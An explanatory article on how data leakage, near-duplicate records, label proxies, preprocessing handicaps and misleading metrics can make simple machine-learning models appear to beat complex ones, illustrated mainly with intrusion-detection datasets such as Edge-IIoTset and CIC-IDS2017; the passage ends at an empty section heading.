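# Data leakage and preprocessing errors that make simple models appear to beat complex ones

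## How a comparison between two models can come out backwards

Machine learning researchers usually judge a method by training two or more models on the same records and comparing their scores on other records. Such studies often find that a simple model, such as naive Bayes or a plain average, matches or beats a far more complex one. Some of these findings are true, but others result from data leakage, which means that a model had information it would lack in real use, or from an error in preparing or scoring the data.

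Suppose a security team wants software that tells attacks from ordinary network traffic. The team has 20,000 connection records, half of them attacks, and compares two detectors. One uses nearest neighbours, which gives each new record the label of the most similar stored record. The other is a neural network, which passes each record through layers of adjustable weights. The team shuffles the records, sets a quarter aside for testing, and finds that nearest neighbours gets 94% of the test records right and the network 92%, so it installs nearest neighbours. On the following month's traffic, nearest neighbours gets 84% right, while the network, which a colleague kept running alongside it, gets 90%.

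Near-duplicate records caused the reversal. An attacker who tries one network port after another produces almost the same short connection thousands of times, and the shuffle put copies in both the training and test sets. Nearest neighbours could label a test record correctly by matching it to a near-copy in the training set. The neural network had fitted broad patterns and gained little from the copies.

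### Data, preparation and models

Each record in such a study has a label, the correct answer, here "attack" or "normal". Researchers fit a model on the training data, choose its settings on the validation data, and measure its performance once, at the end, on the test data. If they instead try many versions on the test data and keep the best, they will tend to keep one that was partly lucky. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured this effect on 2,047 public datasets. Picking the best of ten configurations by test score raised ROC-AUC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, by 0.040 on average. *Data Leakage*, part of the documentation for the dataset-checking tool DataEval, describes the same process on public leaderboards, where people can tune their models using the scores alone, without seeing the test records.

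Preprocessing is all the work done on data before it reaches the model, such as scaling numbers, filling gaps, encoding categories and padding sequences to equal length. Models differ in how much of it they need. Much network data comes as flows, each of which summarises the packets two endpoints exchanged in one connection. A flow may list a duration of 2 seconds beside a count of 3 million bytes. Nearest neighbours works by distance, so without scaling the byte count far outweighs the duration. A neural network, which learns by making small adjustments to its weights, also trains badly on unscaled inputs. Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, call scaling essential for both kinds of learner. Scaling makes no difference to a decision tree, because it compares one value at a time with a threshold.

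"Simple" and "complex" are relative terms. The more complex of two models can represent more kinds of patterns and usually has more parameters or stages. A decision tree is simple compared with a random forest, which averages many trees, but complex compared with a plain average.

A model that is simple in this sense can still memorise. Roth added copies of test records to the training data, at a rate of 10%, and measured how much scores rose above a clean evaluation. Relative to its spread across datasets, this inflation was smallest for naive Bayes (0.37), which treats each feature as separate evidence. It was larger for XGBoost (0.78), which builds trees in sequence, and for random forests (0.90). It was largest for nearest neighbours (1.01) and a single decision tree (1.11).

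### Scoring a detector

An intrusion detection system is software that flags malicious activity in network traffic or on computers. For example, such a system might examine 10,000 flows, 200 of them attacks. The following table, called a confusion matrix, shows its results.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 180 | 20 |
| Normal | 196 | 9,604 |

Accuracy is the share of all flows that the detector gets right: 9,784 of 10,000, or 97.8%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks, 180 of 376, or 0.48. Recall is the share of attacks that set off an alarm, 180 of 200, or 0.90. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal flows that set one off, 196 of 9,800, or 2%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

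*F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)*

F1 is 0.625 for the attack class and 0.989 for the normal class. Macro-F1, the unweighted average of the two, is 0.807.

Switching the detector off raises its accuracy to 98%, because it then labels every flow normal and gets all 9,800 normal flows right. But it catches nothing, and its macro-F1 drops to 0.495.

Chakravorty and Elsayed tested six detectors on DS2OS, a collection of traffic between internet-connected devices in which attacks made up under 3% of the test records. The five detectors built on decision trees were about 96% accurate. They caught 97% of the attacks (recall), but only 43% of their alarms were real (precision), because normal traffic was so plentiful that even a 3.8% false-alarm rate produced more false alarms than real ones. Nearest neighbours had the highest accuracy, 99.2%, and almost every alarm it raised was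 real, but it missed more than a quarter of the attacks. By the counts in their test data, a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 97.2% accurate, higher than all five tree methods.

These measures all depend on the detector's alarm threshold, but ROC-AUC does not. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal flow.

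### The condition for a false win

Any score from an evaluation has three parts:

*measured score = true score + bias + noise*

A model's true score is the average it would score on new data from the setting where it will be used, with the preprocessing it needs and a metric that fits the task. Bias is systematic error in the evaluation. It is positive when a mistake inflates the score and negative when a missing or wrong step handicaps the model. Noise is the effect of chance, such as which records landed in the test data or which random seed the training used.

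Subtract one model's equation from the other's. Leaving noise aside, a simple model that is truly worse comes out ahead when

*bias of simple model − bias of complex model > true lead of complex model*

In the security team's case, the network's true lead was 90 − 84 = 6 points. The copies added 10 points to the nearest-neighbours score and 2 to the network's, a difference of 8. Because 8 exceeds 6, nearest neighbours appeared to win by 2 points, even though it was the worse detector.

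A bias that affects both models equally cancels out of the comparison. Had the copies added 8 points to each score, the team would still have chosen the right detector, though both scores would have been badly wrong. But when two models score closely, even a small bias can change which one comes out ahead. In *Support-Set Target Leakage in Relational Foundation Models during In-Context Learning*, Upendra, Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied models that predict from labelled examples in linked database tables. They gave the examples extra columns derived from the answer and left those columns out of the records to predict. They counted a ranking reversal whenever the difference between two model variants changed sign between the clean and the leaky evaluation, and they found reversals even where the average effect was small. Leakage usually inflates scores, but theirs also lowered some, because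 a model could come to rely on columns that were missing when it had to predict.

Noise alone can also reverse a comparison. In Roth's control runs, which had no leak, a new random seed changed which algorithm looked better 10.4% of the time.

### Four routes to a false win

A leak can be so strong that every model reaches the maximum score. Each model's bias is then the distance from its true score to 1. The weaker model's bias is larger by exactly the stronger model's true lead, so the two models tie. *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (Galal, 2026) documents this in Edge-IIoTset, a standard collection of attack traffic on industrial devices. The dataset's own preparation recipe kept columns that revealed the label. With those columns included, five of six models had an accuracy of 1.0000 and the sixth had 0.99998. After Galal's correction, macro-F1 ranged from 0.70 for naive Bayes to 0.95 for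 gradient boosting, which builds trees in sequence.

Someone who sees only the first set of scores will choose between the tied models by a tiny difference in score or by speed. Choosing by speed is sensible when the tie is real. On a benchmark that Galal rebuilt from the raw recordings, in which no column gives away the label, a decision tree matched a random forest under a random split and ran 342 times as fast. But the tie at 1.0000 was false, and since naive Bayes was more than forty times as fast as gradient boosting, it would have been a reason to choose naive Bayes, the worst of the six models.

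A leak can also raise the simple model's score more than the complex model's, even when neither reaches the maximum. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) ran paired clean and leaky evaluations on eight datasets. One leak came from selecting input features using all the labels, including the test labels. On average, it raised ROC-AUC by about 2.5 points (0.025) for both nearest neighbours and logistic regression, but by only 0.74 points for random forests. Sharma suggests this may be because a forest can discount irrelevant features on its own. With those average gains, a forest that was truly one point better than nearest neighbours would appear about three-quarters of a point worse.

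Data leakage can lead to a wrong conclusion even when it doesn't change which model scores higher. *Scoring Without the Engine* (2026) describes a system for ranking web content and a variant of it that used only text-pattern features. The variant scored 0.16 below the full model when all records from the same search query were kept on one side of the train-test split. In an earlier evaluation, records from the same query had appeared on both sides, and the gap was only 0.04, which made the more expensive features look unnecessary.

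A simple model can also falsely win without any leak if the complex model is at a disadvantage. For example, suppose a decision tree has a true accuracy of 84% and a neural network 90%, and both are given raw byte counts. The tree still gets 84%. If the network drops to 80%, its bias is −10, the difference in bias is 0 − (−10) = 10, and the tree wins by 4 points. An audit that looked only for test information in the training data would miss this problem.

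The last way a comparison can come out backwards is through the scoring. When attacks are rare, accuracy favours the model that most readily predicts "normal", and a switched-off detector, which never raises an alarm, is the extreme case. Even among working models, the choice of metric changed the ranking on 31% of datasets in Roth's experiments. The scoring code can also be wrong when the metric is sound. For a text classifier built on the compression program gzip, the code counted a prediction as correct if either of two candidate labels was correct.

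### What counts as leakage

The standard definition of leakage, from *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman, Rosset and colleagues, 2012), is introducing information about the target (the quantity to predict) that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". Even an accurate feature that is present in every record is a leak if nobody would have it at the moment of prediction.

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) groups eight types of leakage into three categories. The last column gives illustrative examples from network traffic.

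| Category | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test data; preprocessing on all the data; feature selection on all the data; duplicates | The same port-scan flow on both sides |
| Illegitimate features | No subdivision | An address that only the attacking machine used |
| Test data from the wrong population | Test data older than training data; related records on both sides; biased sampling | Flows from one burst of attack traffic on both sides |

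The category of wrong populations broadens the older meaning of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier work did not count biased sampling as leakage, but they include it because it has the same cause, a spurious link between features and outcome, and the same effect. Their scheme does not include handicaps, and their survey treats badly chosen metrics as a separate problem.

Kapoor and Narayanan's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* is the survey usually cited for how common leakage is, and people cite two different totals from it. The July 2022 preprint listed 329 affected papers, drawn from 20 critical reviews in 17 fields. The August 2023 journal version listed 294, from 22 reviews in the same number of fields. The running list on their Princeton University website had reached 648 papers, from 41 reviews in 30 fields, by May 2024.

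The survey's count fell from 329 in the preprint to 294 in the published version, even though it had added reviews. The tables show why. The preprint counted all 62 papers in a radiology review and all 30 in a computer security review, while the running list counts 16 and 22. Two additional neuroimaging reviews contribute 19 papers, so the total is 329 − 46 − 8 + 19 = 294. The number to cite is 294 for the published survey and 648 for the latest count.

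DataEval still gives the larger early figure of 329 and describes these as papers whose findings failed once someone corrected the leakage. The survey did not establish that much, because most of the reviews identified errors by reading papers, without rerunning the analyses. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their total as a lower bound, since errors in code do not show in the text. None of the totals measures how often a leak changed which model won.

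### Errors in the other direction, and fair wins

The inequality also holds with the two models exchanged, so leakage can falsely favor the complex model. In Sharma's experiments, copies of test records added 2.55 points of ROC-AUC to random forests and 0.65 to logistic regression, enough to give a forest a false lead of almost two points. *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (2024) reports a milder case, in which removing leaked samples from the test data considerably reduced a newer neural method's margin over the best earlier methods on one of two datasets. In four studies of civil war prediction, correcting the leakage erased all or nearly all of the complex models' lead. Selection on the test data can also favor a complex model, because it often has more settings to try.

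Simple models can also beat complex ones when there is no leakage. After Galal corrected the preparation of Edge-IIoTset so that no column gave away the label, a single decision tree scored 0.927 in macro-F1 and a small neural network scored 0.786. The two had nearly tied under the leaky preparation, so the leak had hidden the tree's advantage. A larger network, with about 60,000 parameters, scored 0.785 on a single split, so it is unlikely that the small network lost because of its size.

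## Check whether any feature gives away the answer

A label proxy is a feature that reveals the label for reasons unrelated to the task. Network datasets are prone to them because researchers usually stage the attacks themselves. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023) point out in *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets* that if one machine launches every attack in a recording, its address separates attacks from normal traffic perfectly. A model can then score well by learning the address, without learning anything about attacks. The amount of padding can also act as a proxy if attack sequences tend to be shorter than normal ones.

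A strong enough proxy makes all models tie, because even the simplest can use it. If a column holds 1 for every attack and 0 for every normal flow, a one-rule classifier gets every record right just by testing whether that column exceeds 0.5. A deep network can do no better, whatever it could have learned from the other columns. Researchers should therefore look for proxies before comparing models.

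### Two spellings of zero

In Edge-IIoTset, the dataset on which almost every model reached an accuracy of 1.0000, the proxy for the label was the way a zero was written. The data come from a physical testbed of sensors, gateways and attacking machines, and most researchers use one of two ready-made tables, with 157,800 and 2,219,201 rows. Some columns describe MQTT, a messaging protocol for small devices. When a packet has no MQTT message, the table has a zero in the MQTT topic column. The dataset's creators converted the normal and attack recordings to tables separately, and this zero became "0" in the normal files and "0.0" in the attack files.

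The dataset's readme recommends one-hot encoding seven columns, which means replacing each one with a yes-or-no column for every distinct value. The encoding treats "0" and "0.0" as different categories, so the new columns record which file each row came from, and the file determines the label. Galal found that four of the seven columns each separate all the attacks from all the normal rows.

Other encodings have the same problem. Galal tried three common alternatives, which replace each category with an arbitrary number, a rank or its frequency. All three gave the two spellings different values, and a decision tree given any one of the four columns still had an accuracy of 1.0000.

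Reading the columns as numbers hides the fault. Pandas, the Python library that most researchers use to load such tables, turns both spellings of zero into the same number when it treats a column as numeric. Anyone who inspects the columns then sees identical zeros, while an encoder that works on the text gets two different values. Galal, who loaded every column as text for the audit, suggests that this is one reason the fault went unreported for four years. In general, an audit should examine the data in the form the encoder will receive.

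### Measuring what a single column reveals

Galal applied three measures to each column. The MQTT topic column in the smaller table is a convenient example because it has only three distinct values.

| Value | Normal rows | Attack rows |
|---|---|---|
| "0" | 23,055 | 0 |
| "0.0" | 0 | 133,499 |
| "Temperature_and_Humidity" | 1,246 | 0 |

The first check is for token purity. A value, or token, is pure if it occurs under only one label, and the separation rate is the share of rows with a pure value. All three values here are pure, so the separation rate is 157,800 ÷ 157,800 = 1.

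A column can have a high separation rate without helping to predict the labels of new records. A column of unique serial numbers would also score 1, because a value that occurs once can only occur under one label. Galal therefore also measured held-out accuracy by training a decision tree on 80% of the rows, using only the column being checked, and testing it on the other 20%. Serial numbers would fail this test because none of the test values would have appeared in training. The topic column's held-out accuracy was 1.0000.

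Normalised mutual information measures how much the column's value reduces uncertainty about the label, without training a model. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, *H = −Σ p log₂ p*, where *p* is the share of each value. With 15.4% normal rows and 84.6% attacks, the label's entropy is 0.620 bits. Knowing the topic removes all of this uncertainty, so the mutual information *I* is also 0.620 bits. The column's own entropy is 0.665 bits. Dividing the mutual information by the average of the two entropies reproduces Galal's figure:

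*NMI = 2 × I ÷ (H(column) + H(label)) = 2 × 0.620 ÷ (0.665 + 0.620) = 0.965*

The result is slightly below 1 because the column also records which normal rows came from the temperature sensor, a detail unrelated to the label. A column independent of the label scores 0.

Accuracy alone can miss a leak, as the column for the HTTP request method (the type of web request) shows. Its separation rate was 0.39, because 39% of all rows had a value that only attacks had. Yet the tree's accuracy using only this column was 0.8460, exactly what a model gets by calling every row an attack. The tree would have called those 39% of rows attacks anyway, so the leak did not raise its accuracy.

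A column that separates the classes perfectly could be a real sign of an attack. To rule this out, Galal counted the labels for each spelling of zero. Both spellings mean that the field is absent, so nothing that happens on a network could link one of them to attacks. But in all four columns, "0" appeared only in normal rows and "0.0" only in attack rows.

### Scores before and after the correction

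Galal then trained six models on two versions of the smaller table, one prepared according to the readme file and the other with corrections. Each score is an average over 15 test sets, produced by dividing the data into five parts three times and testing on each part in turn.

| Model | Accuracy, as distributed | Accuracy, corrected | Macro-F1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 1.0000 | 0.9752 | 0.9503 |
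| Random forest | 1.0000 | 0.9658 | 0.9343 |
| Decision tree | 1.0000 | 0.9610 | 0.9271 |
| Small neural network | 0.99998 | 0.9095 | 0.7858 |
| Logistic regression | 1.0000 | 0.8993 | 0.7567 |
| Naive Bayes | 1.0000 | 0.8742 | 0.6995 |

With the leak in place, naive Bayes led the neural network by 0.00002, which is equivalent to less than one record in a test set of 31,560 and too small to mean anything. After the correction, the network led by 0.086 in macro-F1.

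The decision tree still beat the neural network, by 0.141 on this table but by only 0.056 on the larger one (0.9390 against 0.8832). The larger table has many more training examples, so part of the tree's advantage may depend on the amount of data. Naive Bayes did worse than both on the larger table, with a macro-F1 of 0.5190.

Galal included naive Bayes as a check for leakage. Because it treats each feature as separate evidence, it can't represent attack patterns that depend on combinations of features. If it still classifies every record correctly in all 15 test sets, the features are probably giving away the answer. A perfect score from a more powerful model is less informative, because people expect such models to do well. A small convolutional network also had an accuracy of 1.0000 under the distributed recipe, and its macro-F1 fell to 0.7598 after the correction.

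A weak model takes little compute to run, but a poor score from it doesn't prove that the data are clean. Suppose the attacks took place in several separate periods. The usual form of naive Bayes for numerical data fits one bell curve to the attack times and another to the normal times, and could easily miss the pattern. A decision tree could split the timeline at the start and end of each period, so it makes sense to test each column with a small tree as well.

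The before-and-after comparison does not isolate the spelling fault, because Galal made four changes at once:

- giving every absent field the same value
- removing duplicate rows before the split
- replacing the text of web requests with properties such as its length
- dropping any column that still separated the classes almost perfectly

Only 0.52% of rows were duplicates, and a separate test suggested that how the text was processed made little difference. Galal concludes that the spelling of zero accounts for most of the fall, but did not test every combination of changes. The overall diagnosis is secure because each of four columns alone was enough to recover the label. The exact gaps between the corrected models are less certain, since processing the text differently could help one model more than another.

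### Allowing for the base rate

The accuracy of a single feature is harder to interpret when one class is rare. In the DS2OS device traffic, a model that labels everything normal is 97.2% accurate. Chakravorty and Elsayed tested each of the twelve original features on its own, and every one reached at least that accuracy, so they all looked like excellent predictors by raw accuracy.

Chakravorty and Elsayed started with a lookup table that gives each value of a feature its most common label. If *L* is the accuracy of this table and *p* is the share of the majority class, the adjusted score is

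*L\* = (L − p) ÷ (1 − p)*

For example, suppose that 1,000 flows include 28 attacks, so that *p* is 0.972, and that a feature has three values.

| Value | Normal | Attack | Lookup prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 2 | Normal | 900 |
| B | 60 | 4 | Normal | 60 |
| C | 12 | 22 | Attack | 22 |

The lookup table gets 982 flows right, so *L* is 0.982 and *L\** is (0.982 − 0.972) ÷ 0.028 = 0.36. *L\** measures the share of errors that the feature removes. Calling everything normal makes 28 errors and the table makes 18, so the feature removes 10 of the 28, or 36%. The 98.2% accuracy makes the feature look much more predictive than this because calling everything normal is already 97.2% accurate.

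On the real data, two features with similar raw accuracy had very different adjusted scores. The type of operation had a raw accuracy of 97.24% but an adjusted score of only 0.015. The timestamp had a raw accuracy of 99.99% and an adjusted score of 0.998. The next-highest adjusted score was 0.497. The attacks took place in consecutive blocks of time, so the time of a record was almost enough to determine its label.

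This score shares a weakness with the separation rate. It uses the same records to build the lookup table and to test it, so a column with a different value in every row gets a perfect score whether or not it predicts anything. Timestamps take many values, so 0.998 is not conclusive by itself. Better evidence comes from models tested on held-out records. With all twelve features, XGBoost had an F1 score of 0.999 for attacks. Without the timestamp it scored 0.90, and without the other address and identifier columns it scored a little over 0.8.

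With the five features that Chakravorty and Elsayed kept, the attack F1 fell from 0.999 to 0.59, but the whole drop can't be attributed to leakage. They also removed the operation type and one other column with an adjusted score near zero, on the grounds that these might not carry over to other systems. Removing them could have lowered F1 too, because a column that predicts little alone can still be useful in combination with others.

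Borderline features can matter more to one model than to another. Chakravorty and Elsayed kept one address column with an adjusted score of 0.333 and removed another with 0.335. When they tested removing the first one too, the attack F1 of the five tree-based models changed by less than 0.001, while that of nearest neighbours fell by 0.046. Nearest neighbours had been about 0.25 ahead, so it would have kept its lead, but a choice like this could reverse a closer comparison.

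### Destination port as a shortcut

Most researchers know to remove addresses and timestamps, but many keep the destination port, a number that indicates which service a connection is for, such as 80 for web pages or 22 for remote logins. In *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2022) trained random forests on only the destination port. They used equal numbers of attacks and normal flows, so guessing would be 50% accurate. On CIC-IDS2017, one of the most widely used intrusion datasets, the port alone gave 91.8% accuracy. For single types of attack within that dataset, accuracy ranged from 94.5% to 99.6%.

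The port works so well because the researchers' simulated users visited only a handful of services, while a port scan tries thousands of ports. The port was much less useful when attacks and normal traffic used the same one. In an older dataset, ISCX-IDS2012, it was only 57.9% accurate at detecting a flood of web requests, because the simulated users were browsing the web too.

Some models can use this shortcut better than others. A decision tree can split the range of port numbers in many places and give each interval its own label. If logistic regression receives the port as a single number, its predicted probability of an attack can only rise or only fall as that number increases. One-hot encoding would remove this limitation, but without it the port can put a tree ahead of logistic regression even if neither has learned anything else about attacks. In Edge-IIoTset, by contrast, all the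 models could use the one-hot columns equally easily.

Automatic feature selection does not protect against this leakage, because it favours the features that best predict the label. D'hooge and colleagues list one well-cited method that picked the destination port as a top feature in CIC-IDS2017. Deleting a column that gives away the answer may not be enough if other features derive from it. Some researchers, for instance, drop the addresses but keep statistics calculated for each address.

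Even classifying by source port alone, which the operating system assigns more or less at random, was 60% to over 90% accurate. Operating systems choose ports from different ranges. One of the authors' Linux machines used ports 32768 to 60999, and a Windows machine used 1025 to 65535. If the attackers run Linux and the victims run Windows, the source port helps tell them apart.

### Faults in the recordings and the labels

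Removing suspicious columns doesn't help when the fault is spread across the ordinary ones. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021), in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, traced CIC-IDS2017 back to its original packets and found errors in how its creators built and labelled the flows. TCP is the protocol that carries most web traffic. A TCP connection ends when both sides have sent a closing message, but the program that built the flows ended each one at the first such message. The last few packets became a separate flow with the same label as the rest of the connection. These fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset.

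The fragments had nothing to do with malicious behaviour, but their details varied with the software that carried out each attack. A random forest learned to tell them apart by features such as header length. When Engelen and colleagues rejoined the fragments to their connections, the F1 score for traffic from infected machines ("bots") fell from 0.60 to 0.53. Scores also fell in several other classes, which suggests that the fragments had been easier to classify than the real attacks.

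Separately, the dataset's creators had labelled all traffic between an attacker and a victim during a given period as an attack, without checking its contents. In two-thirds of cases, the infected machines had tried and failed to contact their controller, and the forest had learned to recognise failed connections instead of bot traffic. Engelen and colleagues relabelled attack flows in which the attacker had sent no data as "attempted", and counted them as normal traffic in their tests. This left 151 of the original 1,507 flows in the class for web password guessing. The F1 score for bots rose to 0.99.

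Wrong labels can therefore lower a score as well as inflate it. But part of the improvement may come from the relabelling itself, because the new labels depend on whether a flow carried data, which the features also record. Overall accuracy was 0.99 on the original, intermediate and final versions of the dataset, so anyone who looked only at that figure would have missed these changes. Engelen and colleagues reported detailed results only for the random forest, so their results don't show how the corrections would affect a comparison between models.

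In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) looked for such faults in seven popular intrusion datasets. They catalogued six warning signs, including wrong labels, attacks with too little variety, and features that predict the label but are unrelated to how an attack works. *Enhancing Trust in NIDS* (Flood, 2025) describes experiments that show how these faults affect comparisons.

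LUCID is a neural network that detects denial-of-service attacks, which try to overwhelm a server. It takes ten features from each of a connection's first ten packets. Flood compared it on CIC-IDS2017 with a random forest that used only three features: two measures of size and the duration. Both were 99.7% accurate. All the attacks had requested the same web page, so in 97% of them the server's replies added up to about 11,595 bytes, a total that never occurred in normal traffic. The forest's accuracy on these data is therefore little evidence that it would match LUCID on a network where attackers request different pages.

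In another experiment, a dataset fault favoured the complex model. Researchers had developed a method that uses data on other attacks to help train a neural network to detect a new type from 100 examples. Flood tested the method on the dataset UNSW-NB15, where it was 88.0% accurate, against 84.8% for an ordinary network. Flood then removed features that predicted attacks suspiciously well and records that looked the same across several attack types. The method's accuracy fell to 83.5%, below the ordinary network's 84.4%. Flood made both changes together, so it is unclear which one erased the lead.

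UNSW-NB15 also shows the limits of testing one column at a time. Flood separated its attacks from normal traffic with 98% accuracy using only the protocol and the "time to live" values. Time to live is a counter that the sender sets and each router lowers by one, so it mainly reflects the sender's operating system and distance. D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues found in *Castles Built on Sand* (2023) that the best single comparison on a time-to-live feature had a ROC-AUC a little above 0.85. An audit that removed only nearly perfect columns would have kept that feature. Testing small groups of related columns together can catch such cases.

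Galal points out that the recordings in Edge-IIoTset were sound and every label was correct, and that the error came in only when someone turned the recordings into tables. This fault falls outside Flood and colleagues' catalogue. An audit therefore has to cover the finished table as well as the experiment behind it.

### Strong features that are legitimate

A feature can also predict attacks well because it describes them well, and removing every strong feature would leave a detector with little to work from. You can tell a strong feature from a proxy by asking whether it would be available when the detector makes a prediction, and whether it would mean the same thing on the network where the detector will run.

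| Feature | Would it exist? | Would it mean the same? |
|---|---|---|
| "0" or "0.0" for an absent field | No, one program would process all live traffic | No |
| Time of a record | Yes | No, new attacks will come at other times |
| Replies totalling 11,595 bytes | Yes | No, this reflects one page on one server |
| Destination port | Yes | Partly |
| Gaps between packets in a slow web attack | Yes | Largely, because the attack works by sending fragments slowly |

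The last row comes from Engelen and colleagues' corrected data. The attack, Slowhttptest, keeps a server busy by sending it pieces of a request at intervals. After the researchers removed the mislabelled flows, the random forest began to use the time between packets, which a human analyst would also look at.

Destination port is the hardest case. Its defenders argue that some attacks target particular services, and password guessing against a remote-login service does tend to use that service's port on any network. Engelen and colleagues consider its use debatable. D'hooge and colleagues want researchers to drop it, arguing that the port is useless if every port in a dataset has the same proportion of attacks, and a shortcut otherwise. This argument is strong for artificial datasets, where the proportions are an accident of the experiment, but weaker for a detector trained on real traffic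 from the network it will protect, where the proportions carry some information. When comparing models, it is practical to run the comparison with and without the port, because if the winner changes, the result depends on the port.

Combining data from several recordings gives further evidence, because a feature that describes how an attack works should keep most of its predictive power in the combined data. *Castles Built on Sand* reports that the best single comparison on one feature had a ROC-AUC of 0.998 for distributed denial-of-service attacks in the corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. For such attacks pooled from three datasets, the best feature reached only 0.728. The pooled data also excluded additional suspect features, so the added variety doesn't explain the whole drop.

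Researchers can report a basic audit in a sentence or two. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), a study of when to replace a deployed detector, lists the identifier and label-derived columns removed from each dataset and reports that no remaining feature separated the classes with a ROC-AUC above about 0.81. An audit report should also name the exact dataset version, because several corrected versions of CIC-IDS2017 exist and an audit of one does not cover the others.

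## Split the data so that related records stay together

Removing the columns that give away the label does not stop leakage through the records themselves. If a test record has a copy or a close relative in the training data, a model can answer from memory. A random split makes this likely. Suppose it puts 80% of the records in the training data and 20% in the test data. For a test record with *k* copies elsewhere in the dataset, the chance that at least one copy is in the training data is about

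*1 − 0.2ᵏ*

This is 80% for one copy, 96% for two and more than 99% for three.

Records can also be related without being copies. Packets from one connection carry similar counters, files by one programmer have similar naming and layout, and flows from one attack burst are produced by the same tool and aimed at the same target within a few minutes. Shuffling the records before splitting them puts records from each group in both the training and test sets.

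Models that memorise locally can gain the most from this leakage, as nearest neighbours and single decision trees did when Roth planted copies. A fully grown decision tree keeps splitting until each leaf holds a single class, so a test record lands in the leaf that its training copy helped to create. Logistic regression has only one weight per feature, so it can't fit each record separately. Large neural networks can also memorise, and sometimes gain more than the simple model.

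Copies are very common in network data. Half of the 12 datasets in *When Simple Model Just Works* (Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues, 2025) would shrink to less than half their size if each sequence of packet sizes and directions appeared only once. The paper tested nearest neighbours on all 12, using only the sizes, timing and directions of the first packets in each flow. Nearest neighbours beat the best published method on two datasets of mobile app traffic and was 0.09 points behind on CIC-IDS2017.

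The copies are a plausible reason for these results, but the size of their effect is uncertain. The complex models' scores came from earlier papers, so the comparison doesn't show how those models would have done without copies. Copies can also lower scores. If six of ten identical flows have one label and four have another, a model whose only input is the flow can classify at most six correctly.

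### Finding copies and near-copies

A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and identical data always have the same hash. Hashing each record in the form the model receives will find exact duplicates, but hashing the original files can miss some of them. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), Larson and Leach audited ten datasets of images made from programs. MalNet-Tiny's creators had removed files with identical hashes, yet 14.9% of its test images matched a training image pixel for pixel. Two Android apps that differ only in their signing certificate have different file hashes, but their code produces the same image.

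Finding near-duplicates requires a measure of similarity and a threshold. Larson and Leach used perceptual hashes, which give similar images similar fingerprints, and counted two images as near-duplicates if at most 4 of the 64 bits differed. On five of the seven datasets they used for training, at most 0.15% of these pairs had different labels, compared with 50% to 99% of random pairs. The rate was much higher on the other two datasets, but it was also much higher among pairs with identical hashes, which suggests bad labels rather than a loose threshold.

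The next step is to merge matching pairs into groups. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go in the same group, even if A and C look different. A loose threshold can therefore link unrelated records into one large group. In *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026), a study of retail product photographs, the largest group had 131 images when the threshold was two bits and 617 when it was six. Grouping was still necessary, because a random split by filename left 60.5% of the test images with an identical copy in the training data.

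After Larson and Leach grouped the near-duplicates, accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 points on five of the seven datasets, with no statistically significant change on the other two. Removing copies also shrinks the training data, which could lower accuracy by itself. To test this, they enlarged a training set with more copies of its own images. Accuracy did not improve, so the smaller training set was not the cause.

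The same split can leak for one model and not for another if the two take different inputs. In MOTIF, a collection of Windows malware, 19.7% of the program images had a near-duplicate, but only 2.2% of the numerical feature vectors did. Removing near-duplicates lowered the image models' scores by 10.5 points but did not lower those of the feature-based models. With the near-duplicates left in, a comparison between an image network and a tree that used the feature vectors would therefore have favoured the network.

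Some near-duplicates do little harm. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of photographs of data-centre hardware, reports a test that put near-duplicates of test images back into the training data, raising the leakage rate from 0 to 37%. Accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points when measured against human labels, but by 3.0 points when measured against labels produced by a model. Each group of near-duplicates shared one machine-made label, so a model that memorised the label scored well even when the label was wrong.

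### Choosing what to keep together

A grouped split puts all the records in a group into the same set, whether training, validation or test. How to group the records depends on what will be new when the model is in use.

| Keep together | Question the test answers |
|---|---|
| Copies and near-copies | Can the model label a record unlike those it has seen? |
| Packets of one flow | Can it label a new connection? |
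| Flows of one attack burst | Can it detect another run of the attack? |
| Files by one author | Can it handle a new author's code? |
| Traffic from one device | Can it monitor a new device? |
| Records up to a given date | Can it handle later data? |

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Hash the model's inputs and group identical records.
2. Add near-duplicates to the groups, and check a sample of the matches.
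3. Merge groups that share a flow, device, author or other chosen unit.
4. Assign whole groups to each side, or divide the data by date.
5. Count the records of every class on each side, and search again for copies that cross the split.

The final search matters because copies of a record may fall outside the unit chosen for the split. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for checking biomedical models, found 21,435 pairs of near-duplicate samples in a workflow that held out whole studies. Public collections often include the same sample in more than one study. A search for copies can also miss related records that don't look alike. In E-Waste-Bench, some training images came from the same web page as a test image but did not resemble it. Removing them lowered accuracy by a further 0.7 points.

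In a time split, all the training data should predate the test data. Copies of a record can still end up on both sides, because old software and old attacks reappear. Moving the later copies into the training data would break the time order, so the usual remedy is to also report a score on only the test records that have no match in the training data.

### Packets from the same connection

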